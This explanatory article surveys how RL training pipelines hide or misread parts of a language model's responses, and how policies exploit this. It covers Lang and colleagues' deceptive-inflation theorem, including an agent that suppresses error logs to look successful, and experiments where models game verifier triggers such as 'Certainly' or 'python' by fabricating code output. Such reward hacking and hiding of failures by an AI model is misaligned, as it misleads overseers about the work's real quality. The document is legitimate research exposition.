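# Blind spots of reward models: truncation, tokenization, input length, language and format

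## How a response becomes a reward, and where text is lost

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to improve a large language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes responses to prompts, a scorer assigns each response a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be another language model or an ordinary program. It seldom receives exactly what the model wrote, because other software first converts, trims and reformats the text. Many scorers are also unreliable on some lengths, languages or notations, even when they receive the whole text. A *blind spot* is a set of responses on which the reward fails to follow quality for one of these reasons.

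Developers use two main versions of the method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from choices that people or another AI made between responses, then scores new responses in their place. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from checking the response against a known answer or a set of tests, which suits mathematics and programming. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes recipes that combine the two. For example, the last training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 mixed checkable problems with rewards from preference models.

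### Tokens, policies and the training loop

Language models work on tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer splits text into common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks, and gives each piece a number. In English, a token averages about four characters. A few special tokens don't represent text. One marks the start of a sequence, another marks its end, and padding tokens fill out the shorter texts in a batch. A model generates one token at a time until it produces the end-of-sequence token or fills its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Training usually sets a lower maximum, called the generation limit, because long responses take more time and memory.

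The model in training goes by the name of *policy*. At each step it writes responses to a batch of prompts, the scorer rates them, and the algorithm moves the model's parameters θ roughly in the direction

A · ∇θ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y on prompt x. A is the advantage, a measure of how much better the response did than expected. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Where the expectation comes from depends on the algorithm.

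Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a critic, a second model that predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. PPO also limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability has moved a set fraction away from its value under the old policy in the desired direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

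A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose four responses to a prompt receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct response gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others get −0.5 each. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Lambert explains that GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. Training therefore makes a paragraph the scorer never received more or less likely along with the paragraphs it did receive. Both algorithms often penalize the policy for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model, though many recipes for training reasoning models now turn this penalty off.

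### Three kinds of scorer

To build a standard reward model, developers add a small linear layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number. They train it on pairs of responses with the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where y_c is the response that people chose, y_r is the one they rejected, and σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Only the difference counts, so the score has no natural zero. The number comes from the model's internal state at one position, normally the end-of-sequence token or the last token that isn't padding. These models read from left to right, and only the last position has the whole text behind it. The price is that the model takes its reading from whatever happens to sit at the end of the input, be it a finished sentence, a stray marker or half a word.

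A judge is a language model that receives instructions, the prompt and one or more responses, and writes a verdict. Software then has to extract the verdict from the judge's text. Lambert reprints a well-known judging prompt that asks for a short explanation followed by the letter A, B or C in double square brackets. In an example from *Reward Loop*, a documentation page for the open-source training library verl, the judge gets the problem and the solution and may write up to 4,096 tokens, from which a function extracts the score. The example samples the verdict at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness, so the same response can get different scores. Lambert mentions setting the temperature to 0 as a common trick for steadier ratings.

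A rule-based verifier is a program that looks for the final answer in a response, normalizes the notation and compares the result with a reference. For code, it runs tests instead. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the company's open-source TRL library, includes a sample function that reads the contents of the first LaTeX `\boxed{}` command and returns 1 if they match the reference character for character, otherwise 0. It ignores everything else in the response. Its search pattern also stops at the first closing brace, so it extracts `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` and returns 0. The function is a teaching example, and verifiers for serious training runs are more robust, but they are the same kind of program.

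### One response, step by step

Suppose a policy answers a maths problem in 3,000 tokens, or about 12,000 characters. The first 2,600 tokens are reasoning, and the rest are a written solution whose last line gives the answer, one half. The policy then emits its end-of-sequence token. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the GRPO program in TRL, implements most of the steps that follow.

The generation limit applies while the policy is writing. Hugging Face once set the default at 256 tokens, while a recipe for long reasoning in its *TRL documentation* allows 32,768. With a limit of 2,048, the policy would not write the last 952 tokens of this 3,000-token response, which include the answer. A limit of 4,096 would leave room for the whole response.

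The trainer now decodes the tokens back into text and, like verl, leaves out the special ones. This removes the end-of-sequence token, the only sure sign that the policy had finished. The trainer can still detect truncation because it keeps the token IDs. It counts a response as truncated if the last token is neither an end-of-sequence token nor padding, and some recipes penalize responses that lack an end-of-sequence token. The trainer also passes the token IDs to custom reward functions, but a reward model receives only the text.

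Some scorers also discard the reasoning. A copy of TRL's documentation on Mintlify describes a reward function that scores only the text after the reasoning, which in this example is the last 400 tokens. This prevents a stray number in the working from being mistaken for the answer, but it also means the reward cannot depend on anything in the first 2,600 tokens.

If the scorer is a program, the trainer passes it the text directly. If the scorer is a reward model and the prompt is a conversation, the trainer first applies the reward model's chat template, the markup that separates the user's words from the assistant's. The template that Lambert prints trims white space from both ends of a message and adds a closing marker, whether or not the policy produced one. With a template like that, a response cut off mid-sentence by the generation limit reaches the reward model formatted as a finished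 turn. For plain-text prompts, Hugging Face's trainer joins the prompt and response without adding special tokens, so even a complete response arrives without an end marker.

The reward model's own tokenizer then turns the text into numbers again. It may split the text differently, so that 3,000 tokens become 3,300, for example. Other mismatches can also arise at this step.

The scorer may then apply its own length limit. Hugging Face's trainer sets none at this step and passes on text of any length. If a pipeline does set a limit, such as 2,048 tokens, what is lost depends on which end it cuts. Cutting the end removes the answer, so the reward model computes its score at a token partway through the working. Cutting the beginning keeps the answer but removes the problem it is supposed to solve.

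Programs shorten text too, usually for speed. The verifier in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* keeps only the last 300 characters, about 2.5% of this response. According to a comment in the code, the longest answer in MATH-500, a standard set of test problems, has 159 characters. XTuner, another training library, makes the same cut because pattern matching on very long strings can be slow. Its code treats 300 characters as "a safe approximation for 300 tokens", though 300 characters of English prose is about 75 tokens.

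The scoring call itself can fail for reasons that have little to do with the answer. verl's default reward manager scores responses one at a time, and a long, degenerate output can hold up the whole training run while a pattern matcher works through it. An optional time limit ends such a call and records a reward of 0.0, even if the response is correct.

The last step is parsing. NVIDIA's verifier takes what follows the last "Answer:" on its line, keeps the part after any equals sign, deletes words such as "dollars" and "inches", and compares the remainder with the reference as a string. If the policy had added 400 characters of closing remarks after its answer, the answer would fall outside the 300 characters the verifier reads, and a correct solution would earn 0. A judge's verdict must also be parsed, and the parser will find no verdict if the judge reaches its own token limit before giving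 one.

### Unseen text, misread text and dropped samples

Two functions describe this process. Let T(x, y) be the final input to the scorer for prompt x and response y, and let f be the scorer. The *observed reward* is f(T(x, y)). The *true reward* is what the scorer would assign if it received the full prompt and response and scored them correctly.

*Unseen text* is text that T removes. If two responses differ only in unseen text, T produces the same output for both, so a deterministic scorer must give them the same reward. With NVIDIA's verifier, the policy could replace the first 11,700 characters of the response above with nonsense and still get a reward of 1.0. Fixing this requires changing T, because a better scorer would still receive the same input for both responses.

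*Misread text* reaches the scorer, but in a form that the scorer handles unreliably. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal but may be treated as different by a string-matching checker. A better scorer can help, as can a pipeline that first converts the answer to a standard form.

A *dropped sample* is a response that the trainer leaves out of the update, so the policy gets no direct signal from it. TRL has a setting for this, off by default. According to Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation*, it excludes truncated responses from the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Those responses can still affect the rest of the group, because Hugging Face's code includes their rewards in the average. Suppose one of the three zeros in the earlier group of four came from a truncated response.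 The correct response keeps its advantage of 1.5, but it would get about 1.15 if the trainer also removed the truncated response from the average.

In TRL, a reward function can return no value for a response. If that function is the only one in use and the trainer sums rewards before normalizing them, the trainer keeps the response and gives it a reward of 0, so it counts as a failure next to any response that earned 1.

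A scorer that gives a yes-or-no reward can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a bad response that it accepts, and a *false negative* is a good response that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi measure the rates of these errors as P(observed = 1 | true = 0), the share of bad responses that pass, and P(observed = 0 | true = 1), the share of good responses that fail. Rejecting "1/2" when the reference is "0.5" is a false negative. They report that some judges approve a response consisting of a single colon, which is a false positive. Whether a response counts as good depends on what the designer wants to reward. A right answer reached through flawed steps is a good response if only the answer matters, but accepting it is a false positive if the reasoning is supposed to be valid. Likewise, losing the 11,700 characters that NVIDIA's verifier discards doesn't matter if the designer cares only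 about the last line.

*Reward hacking* means raising the observed reward without raising the true reward. False positives lead to reward hacking only if the policy produces such responses often enough for training to reinforce them. The algorithm then treats a mistaken reward of 1 the same as a deserved one, and GRPO, as Gupta and Joshi note, amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

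## When an unseen or misread region can be exploited

Since the reward cannot depend on unseen text, flaws in that text do not lower it. How training changes the text depends on whether the policy also benefits from the flaws.

### A response with a hidden half

Suppose every response has two halves that matter equally, and the scorer receives only the first. Policy A gets each half right 70% of the time. Policy B gets the visible half right 90% of the time and the hidden half 20% of the time.

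| | Visible half | Hidden half | Observed reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Policy B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Training on the observed reward favours B, the worse policy. Scoring more cautiously wouldn't help much. If the scorer treated every hidden half as right 70% of the time, A would score 0.70 and B 0.80. Any fixed estimate adds the same amount to both scores, so B stays ahead. To rank the policies correctly, the scorer would have to use information about the hidden halves that these two policies produce.

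### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the general case for RLHF. Their policy produces a sequence of states s with a true return G(s), the sum of the rewards along the way. A human evaluator receives only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and fills in the rest with a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence that might lie behind observation o. The evaluator then compares observations by the average return they expect under that belief, and usually picks the better one. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it learns

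G_obs(s) = the average of G under the belief B( · | O(s))

Let J(π) be the average of G over policy π's outputs, and J_obs(π) the average of G_obs. With unlimited comparisons and observations determined by the states, RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs. For a truncated response, s is the full text and O(s) is the part that reaches the scorer.

The evaluator can err in either direction:

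E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), the overestimation error

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)), the underestimation error

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower, so it gives up real value to make its good work visible. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire hour-long weekly meeting with an adviser going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

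Their theorem compares a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J with one that is optimal for J but not for J_obs. If observations are deterministic, the J_obs-optimal policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average E⁺ minus the average E⁻. Going from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so this difference must grow, which can happen only if the average E⁺ rises or the average E⁻ falls. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which the gain in evaluation error must be at least as large as the loss in true return. In the example above, B gains 0.35 in error and loses 0.15 in quality.

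B shows both failures. If the scorer scores the hidden half as if it were as good as the visible one, and the two halves are right or wrong independently, the average overestimation error rises from 0.105 under A to 0.36 under B, while the average underestimation error drops from 0.105 to 0.01. Neither failure requires intent, and B counts as deceptive under the definition even if nothing in the model represents the cutoff.

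Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a software agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's computing toolkit. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as no attempt. Success gives a total return of 11, stopping after the drivers gives 1, a visible failure gives −4 and a hidden failure gives −5. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the average return is 3.5 with errors visible and 3 with errors suppressed. But an evaluator who thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean "failed" or "not attempted" values that log at −2, which gives the suppressing policy an average observed return of 4.5. Suppression has the lower observed return only when the evaluator puts the chance that a silent log hides a failure above 5/6.

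Suspicion also has a drawback. In a companion example, a successful installation normally produces no message. An evaluator who doubts silent successes trains the agent to print long logs that the evaluator would rather not read.

### Assumptions and remedies

The evaluator in this model is idealized. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't compute expected returns or assign probabilities to whole sequences of states. They consider the model optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

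For reward models, a more important assumption is that the evaluator's belief doesn't update as the policy changes. An evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it could work out how good its hidden behaviour is on average, so J_obs would equal J. A frozen reward model can't do this. It keeps scoring a given opening as if the unseen part still resembled its training data, even as the policy moves away from that data.

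Lang and colleagues' main remedy is to build the evaluator's belief into the learning algorithm, so that it treats feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator thought had happened. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it three times, one of which they attribute to luck. Even with unlimited data, the correction can't distinguish two return functions that have the same average under every belief the evaluator might hold, because they produce identical feedback. When no such ambiguity exists, small mistakes in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the learned return.

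Specifying an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence is impractical for a realistic task, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model beliefs about a smaller set of features. In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. An algorithm that accounted for this mistake could reward actual grasping. Lang and Forré's proposal is still theoretical, and Li and colleagues object that manually specified belief models don't carry over to open-ended tasks.

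Lang and colleagues also suggest mixing resource-intensive full evaluations with less demanding partial ones, or letting evaluators question the policy. Truncation is easier to fix than most of the problems they had in mind, because the pipeline already has the missing text and can often pass it to the reward model.

### Why unseen does not mean rewarded

A third policy, C, that is right 90% of the time in the visible half and 70% in the hidden half would earn the same 0.90 as policy B in the table above. The reward therefore doesn't favor B over C, so any drop in hidden-half accuracy during training must have another cause.

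The update rule, A · ∇θ log π(y | x), shows what happens when nothing does. Split the response into a visible beginning v and a hidden ending h. The gradient then has one part for each:

A · ∇θ log π(v | x) + A · ∇θ log π(h | x, v)

The advantage A doesn't depend on h, and ∇θ log π(h | x, v) averages to zero over all the endings the policy might write after a given beginning. In expectation, then, this term doesn't push the hidden ending in any direction. A single update still reinforces whatever ending happened to follow a good beginning, and these chance effects add up to random drift. The policy also uses the same parameters for visible and hidden text, so training on the visible text can change the hidden text too.

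Text that the reward model cannot see gets systematically worse when making it worse can raise the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a strong version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, for a world where several valued attributes draw on a limited resource and the reward covers only some of them. If optimization converges, every attribute outside the reward ends at its minimum, because any resource keeping it above the minimum could have gone towards a rewarded attribute.

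Whether their result applies to a blind spot depends on what the visible and hidden text compete for. If there is a length penalty on the whole response, the policy can raise its reward by shortening the hidden part. Without one, a sloppy ending doesn't improve the beginning, which the policy has already written. The two may still compete for the model's limited capacity, if learning to write better beginnings makes it worse at endings.

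A policy can also gain reward by moving text out of the scorer's input. If the scorer deducts points for errors, a claim that may be wrong loses fewer points after the cutoff than before it. The suppressed error messages in the CUDA example are another case of this.

The position of the hidden text also matters, because earlier text affects what the model writes later. If a pipeline strips the reasoning from the start of a response and scores only the final answer, training reinforces whatever reasoning tends to precede high-scoring answers, even if that reasoning is unsound.

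### When misread text pays

Misread text can change the reward directly, but many scoring errors still give the policy nothing to learn. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled a verifier that makes mistakes at random. Let p be the share of incorrect responses to a prompt, and let Y be Youden's index, the share of good responses that the verifier accepts minus the share of bad ones that it accepts. Under GRPO, p changes at the rate

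dp/dt = −η · Y · p²(1 − p)² / sd(p)

where η is the learning rate and sd(p) is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. A verifier that accepts 80% of good responses and 30% of bad ones has Y = 0.5. As long as Y is positive, incorrect responses die out, and noise only makes this slower. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero it gets worse. Training runs on Python problems with artificial noise changed direction at zero, as the model predicts.

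The same equation has a limit at p = 1. If the policy never writes a correct response, training cannot reinforce one, and the same is true of a response that would fool the scorer.

Random errors are easier to handle than systematic ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is right or wrong, and *systematic* if it depends on some property of the prompt or response, such as a keyword or a notation. A policy can learn to produce or avoid such a property, called a trigger in the rest of this section. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

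A policy can therefore exploit such a region only if it already produces the trigger sometimes and responses with the trigger earn more than the alternatives. The trigger can be quite rare at first because training runs sample so many responses. Egashira and colleagues sampled 256 responses per step for 500 steps, or 128,000 in all. In a run of that size, a trigger that appears once in 10,000 responses would turn up about 13 times even if its frequency never rose, while one that appears once in ten million would almost certainly never turn up.

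### Triggers planted in a verifier

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. They always had the correct answer, so they could introduce one error at a time into an otherwise perfect verifier and track real accuracy alongside the reward. Before training, the models solved 21% and 16% of the problems, respectively, at the sampling settings used in training. The table gives their accuracy after training on 500 new problems.

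| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in responses that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
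| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers did far less damage than one that could be fooled by a single word. The effect also depended heavily on the word, because the models learned the behaviour that usually goes with it. With "Certainly", they opened politely and then did mostly correct arithmetic, while with "python" they wrote code and made up its output.

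To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a trigger: the average true advantage of the responses that contain it. It is positive if those responses are better than the policy's average. They then ran 51 more training runs with OLMo3-7B, each with a different three-word trigger that appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's initial responses. Four of them show the pattern:

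| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt endlessly. "Let me verify" was just as bad a sign at the start of training, but the model stopped writing it and learned to solve the problems. One possible reason, based on Rad and colleagues' model, is that among behaviours that earn equal reward, the most common one at the start tends to crowd out the rest, and a correct answer also earns a reward of 1.

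How often the false positive occurs also matters. When "python" triggered it only 80% of the time, training slowed badly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit it, and accuracy rose almost as it did with a perfect verifier. The simple explanation is that made-up output now received a reward of 1 about half the time, while a correct answer received it every time. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result to a conditional advantage that is too low. That can't be right, because conditional advantage depends on the true reward and stays the same however often the flawed verifier misfires.

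Other runs suggest that the harm depends on how easily the policy can reach the trigger. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" on this task, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. When the verifier accepted any response within a certain range of lengths, learning was only delayed in most runs, because length is hard to control precisely. Ranges near 300 did more harm because responses averaged about that length even under a perfect verifier.

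False negatives did less damage, even when they affected almost every response. One verifier gave zero to every response that a language detector classified as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the detector. Both models still learned the arithmetic. But a policy can't avoid every false negative by changing how it writes. If a verifier rejects all answers to one kind of question, the policy learns nothing from those questions.

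Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but also learned to solve the problem.

These are artificial errors on a single arithmetic task, but the main pattern held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

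### Error rates and natural errors

The main finding of Gupta and Joshi's review is that the type of a verifier's errors predicts the outcome of training better than their frequency does. Random noise usually just delays learning, whereas exploitable false positives can stall it or make the policy collapse (in one case onto empty answers). Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger gradually reduce accuracy or do limited harm. Egashira and colleagues showed this especially clearly by removing half the tolerance of the verifier that accepts near misses, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. The verifier then made strictly fewer mistakes, yet the trained models were worse, probably because the reward pushed them towards consistently over- or underestimating.

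Random noise isn't always harmless, though. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a maths benchmark after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. Of the 46 studies in their review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so it is hard to say which result is typical.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a language-model judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise, certain words or a particular format. Qwen3-4B exploited the bonus in six of the eight setups, starting between training steps 68 and 478. Wang and colleagues suspect it missed the other two because the features were too rare in those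 tasks.

They separate how quickly a policy finds a bias from how quickly it then exploits it. Policies tended to find the bias later when the rewarded feature was less common in successful responses than in failed ones during the first 60 steps, though six runs are few to establish a trend. Exploitation grew slowly for the format bonus, perhaps because the model struggled to produce the format. It succeeded 66% of the time when asked for the format directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The self-praise bonus did the most harm on health questions, where the model scored 36.1 after training with the bonus, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

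Models do not always learn to exploit accidental flaws in a reward. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models from three families against weak unit tests that accepted some programs they should have rejected. The share of false positives did not grow in any family, even when training ran for twice as long. The tests still accepted good programs more often than bad ones, and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts no amplification under that condition. However, close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated on tasks that Zhang could identify in advance.

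## Responses cut off by the generation limit

A response that reaches the generation limit stops there, often in the middle of a calculation. The policy never wrote the missing part, whereas text removed by a scorer's own length limit still exists somewhere in the pipeline. The developer has to either give the unfinished response a more or less arbitrary score or leave it out of training, and this choice affects how often the policy finishes its responses.

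### Why an unfinished response has no proper score

A reward model can output a number at any token, but its training makes only one of those numbers meaningful. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an early OpenAI system that summarized Reddit posts. The training loss corrected the reward model's output only at the end-of-sequence token, so its outputs elsewhere are by-products. For one summary, the model's output starts near −5, reaches −1.83 at the word "alone", 0.24 at the question mark that follows, and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token. If the generation limit had been two tokens shorter, the summary would have lost only its question mark and end-of-sequence token, but its score would have been −1.83 instead of 0.65.

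In all the responses examined, the reward model's outputs before the end of the response were almost always negative. An unfinished response therefore tends to get a low score, but only by accident, and how low depends on the word where it stopped.

When the generation limit cuts off a response before its final answer, a rule-based verifier returns 0. As He, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, some of these responses would have been correct with a higher limit. These false negatives are systematic because they depend on length, and a policy can avoid them by writing shorter responses.

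### A fixed penalty for not finishing

Early RLHF work replaced the reward model's score for an unfinished response with a fixed low reward. Practitioners call this the EOS trick, after the end-of-sequence token. The summaries from OpenAI's original model always ended within 48 tokens. Huang and colleagues suspect that its training program always sampled exactly 48 tokens, blanked out whatever followed the first end-of-sequence token, and gave a reward of −1 if there was none. They used the same procedure with a limit of 53 tokens because their tokenizer split the text slightly differently.

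Giving a cut-off response a score of −1 punishes the policy only if finishing would have scored higher. Huang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0, but individual summaries still varied a lot. For one post, a finished summary by a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning scored −3.4, and the human reference scored −1.7. Writing until the limit would have scored higher than either. Finishing becomes the better option once the policy can write summaries that score above −1, as the trained policy did on this post with 2.9.

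Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used a much larger penalty, a reward such as −10, for responses that reached their limit of 1,024 tokens. None of the earlier open-source PPO programs in their comparison had such a rule. At −10, a bad response that finishes almost always gets a higher reward than one that is cut off. But a good answer that runs one token too long is penalized as heavily as endless repetition.

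The size of the penalty also determines how much risk of a cut-off the policy learns to accept. Suppose it can write a short answer that scores 2 and always finishes, or a longer one that scores 3 but sometimes hits the limit. If a cut-off answer scores −1, the longer answer has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a cut-off is below 25%. If it scores −10, the chance must be below about 8%. A large penalty therefore teaches the policy to keep its answers well below the limit, even on questions that need a long answer. Some pressure towards shorter answers may be welcome, since many reward models favour long responses.

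The penalty can only reinforce finishing if the policy sometimes finishes, and a small mistake in supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example responses, can prevent that. Many pipelines also use the end-of-sequence token as padding and leave padding out of the loss. This excludes the real end-of-sequence tokens too, so the model isn't trained to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their trained policies always learned to end their summaries.

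### Limits for reasoning models

Reasoning models made cut-offs much more common. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are often used as a starting point for further training, average over 10,000 tokens per response on problems from AIME 2024, an American maths competition. He et al. began training their 7-billion-parameter maths model with a limit of roughly 8,000 tokens, which at first cut off about 40% of its responses. They gave those responses a reward of 0, the same as wrong answers.

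If cut-off responses earn nothing, then for each prompt

overall accuracy = (share of responses that finish) × (accuracy of those that finish)

and the policy can raise the reward through either factor. He and colleagues saw it do one before the other. In the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose because far fewer responses hit the limit, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. Only later did the finished responses start to get better. *PAEC*, a 2026 paper on a different training method, reports a similar fall in cut-offs. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses hit the limit at the start of training, and the share then dropped quickly and stayed low.

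He and colleagues' model learned to write much shorter responses with little effect on accuracy. By the end of the training stage with an 8K-token limit, it averaged about 5,400 tokens per response when tested with a 32K limit, down from 12,500, with comparable accuracy on AIME 2024. When they raised the training limit in later stages, both length and accuracy went up again.

If cut-off responses get a reward of 0 and the limit cuts off every response to a prompt, all the rewards are the same and GRPO learns nothing from that prompt. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) calls this "reward starvation". To address it, the method puts several problems into one prompt and has the policy solve them in order. Two cut-off responses can then earn different rewards because one got through more problems than the other. The method used about 80% fewer tokens per training step with models of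 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Another approach is to make the penalty gradual. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced a widely used version in *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training recipe for reasoning models. Their verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They add a length term to it, which for a response of |y| tokens is

0, if |y| ≤ L_max − L_margin

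((L_max − L_margin) − |y|) / L_margin, if L_max − L_margin < |y| ≤ L_max

−1, if |y| > L_max

L_max is 20,480 tokens and L_margin is 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384. A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the margin and loses 0.5, so it earns 0.5 if it is correct. A correct response that uses all 20,480 tokens earns 0, which is still more than a wrong answer of any length earns.

The formula also distinguishes two failures that a plain verifier scores the same. A response that runs out of room without an answer gets −2 in total, −1 from the verifier and −1 for length, while a wrong guess before the margin gets only −1. A policy that is unlikely to find the answer therefore scores higher by guessing and stopping than by continuing. This is useful if short responses are the goal, but it also rewards giving up early on hard problems.

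More elaborate penalties may not add much. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) treats a hard cut-off as a special case of a length reward, with the context window as the target length. *DLER* (2025) compares several length rewards on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Once the rest of the training recipe was improved, giving zero reward to every response over a target length worked about as well as the more complicated formulas. Changing the formula mostly traded accuracy against length.

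### Dropping cut-off responses instead

The ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers worried that any penalty would disrupt training by punishing sound reasoning for its length, so they also tried *overlong filtering*, which leaves cut-off responses out of the loss. Adding the filter to their basic GRPO run with Qwen2.5-32B raised its AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%. Changing the PPO-style clipping then raised it to 38%, and adding the gradual length penalty raised it to 41%. Because each change was added to the earlier ones, these figures don't directly compare the filter with the penalty.

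He and colleagues compared the options directly, at the 8K limit with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. One run kept cut-off responses in training with a reward of zero. A second dropped them from the loss but still counted their zero rewards in the group's mean and standard deviation, as TRL's setting does. A third removed them before calculating the group statistics.

With the last option, accuracy among finished responses kept rising, as intended, but more and more responses hit the limit and overall accuracy fell. He and colleagues say this appears to be "a form of reward hacking". Dropping the responses after the group calculation gave results between the other two. When tested with a 32K limit, which few responses reach, all three models had the same accuracy on AIME 2024. The model trained with zeros used fewer tokens, so He and colleagues left the filter out of their final recipe.

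The order of operations matters in the earlier group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, where one of the zeros came from a cut-off response. If that zero stays in the average, the advantages of the three finished responses add up to 0.5, so training favours finishing overall. If the trainer removes the cut-off response first, they add up to 0, and training still favours good finished responses over bad ones but no longer favours finished responses over unfinished ones.

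Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tested filtering at four limits. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths in stages, and began each new stage from the better model of the previous one. At 8K, where about 30% of responses hit the limit at the start, filtering clearly helped. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K it hurt, as the scores after that last stage show:

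| Last stage at 32K | Limit in the test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With filtering | 32K | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Without filtering | 32K | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| With filtering | 64K | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Without filtering | 64K | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

Some of these gaps are small. Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at about 0.7 points, so a 1.2-point gap between two models could be chance. The 3-point gap on the newer LiveCodeBench programming problems is harder to attribute to chance. The model trained without filtering also stayed ahead with a 64K limit. An earlier project, DeepCoder, had suggested that filtering helps a model use longer limits than the one it trained with, but these results suggest the opposite.

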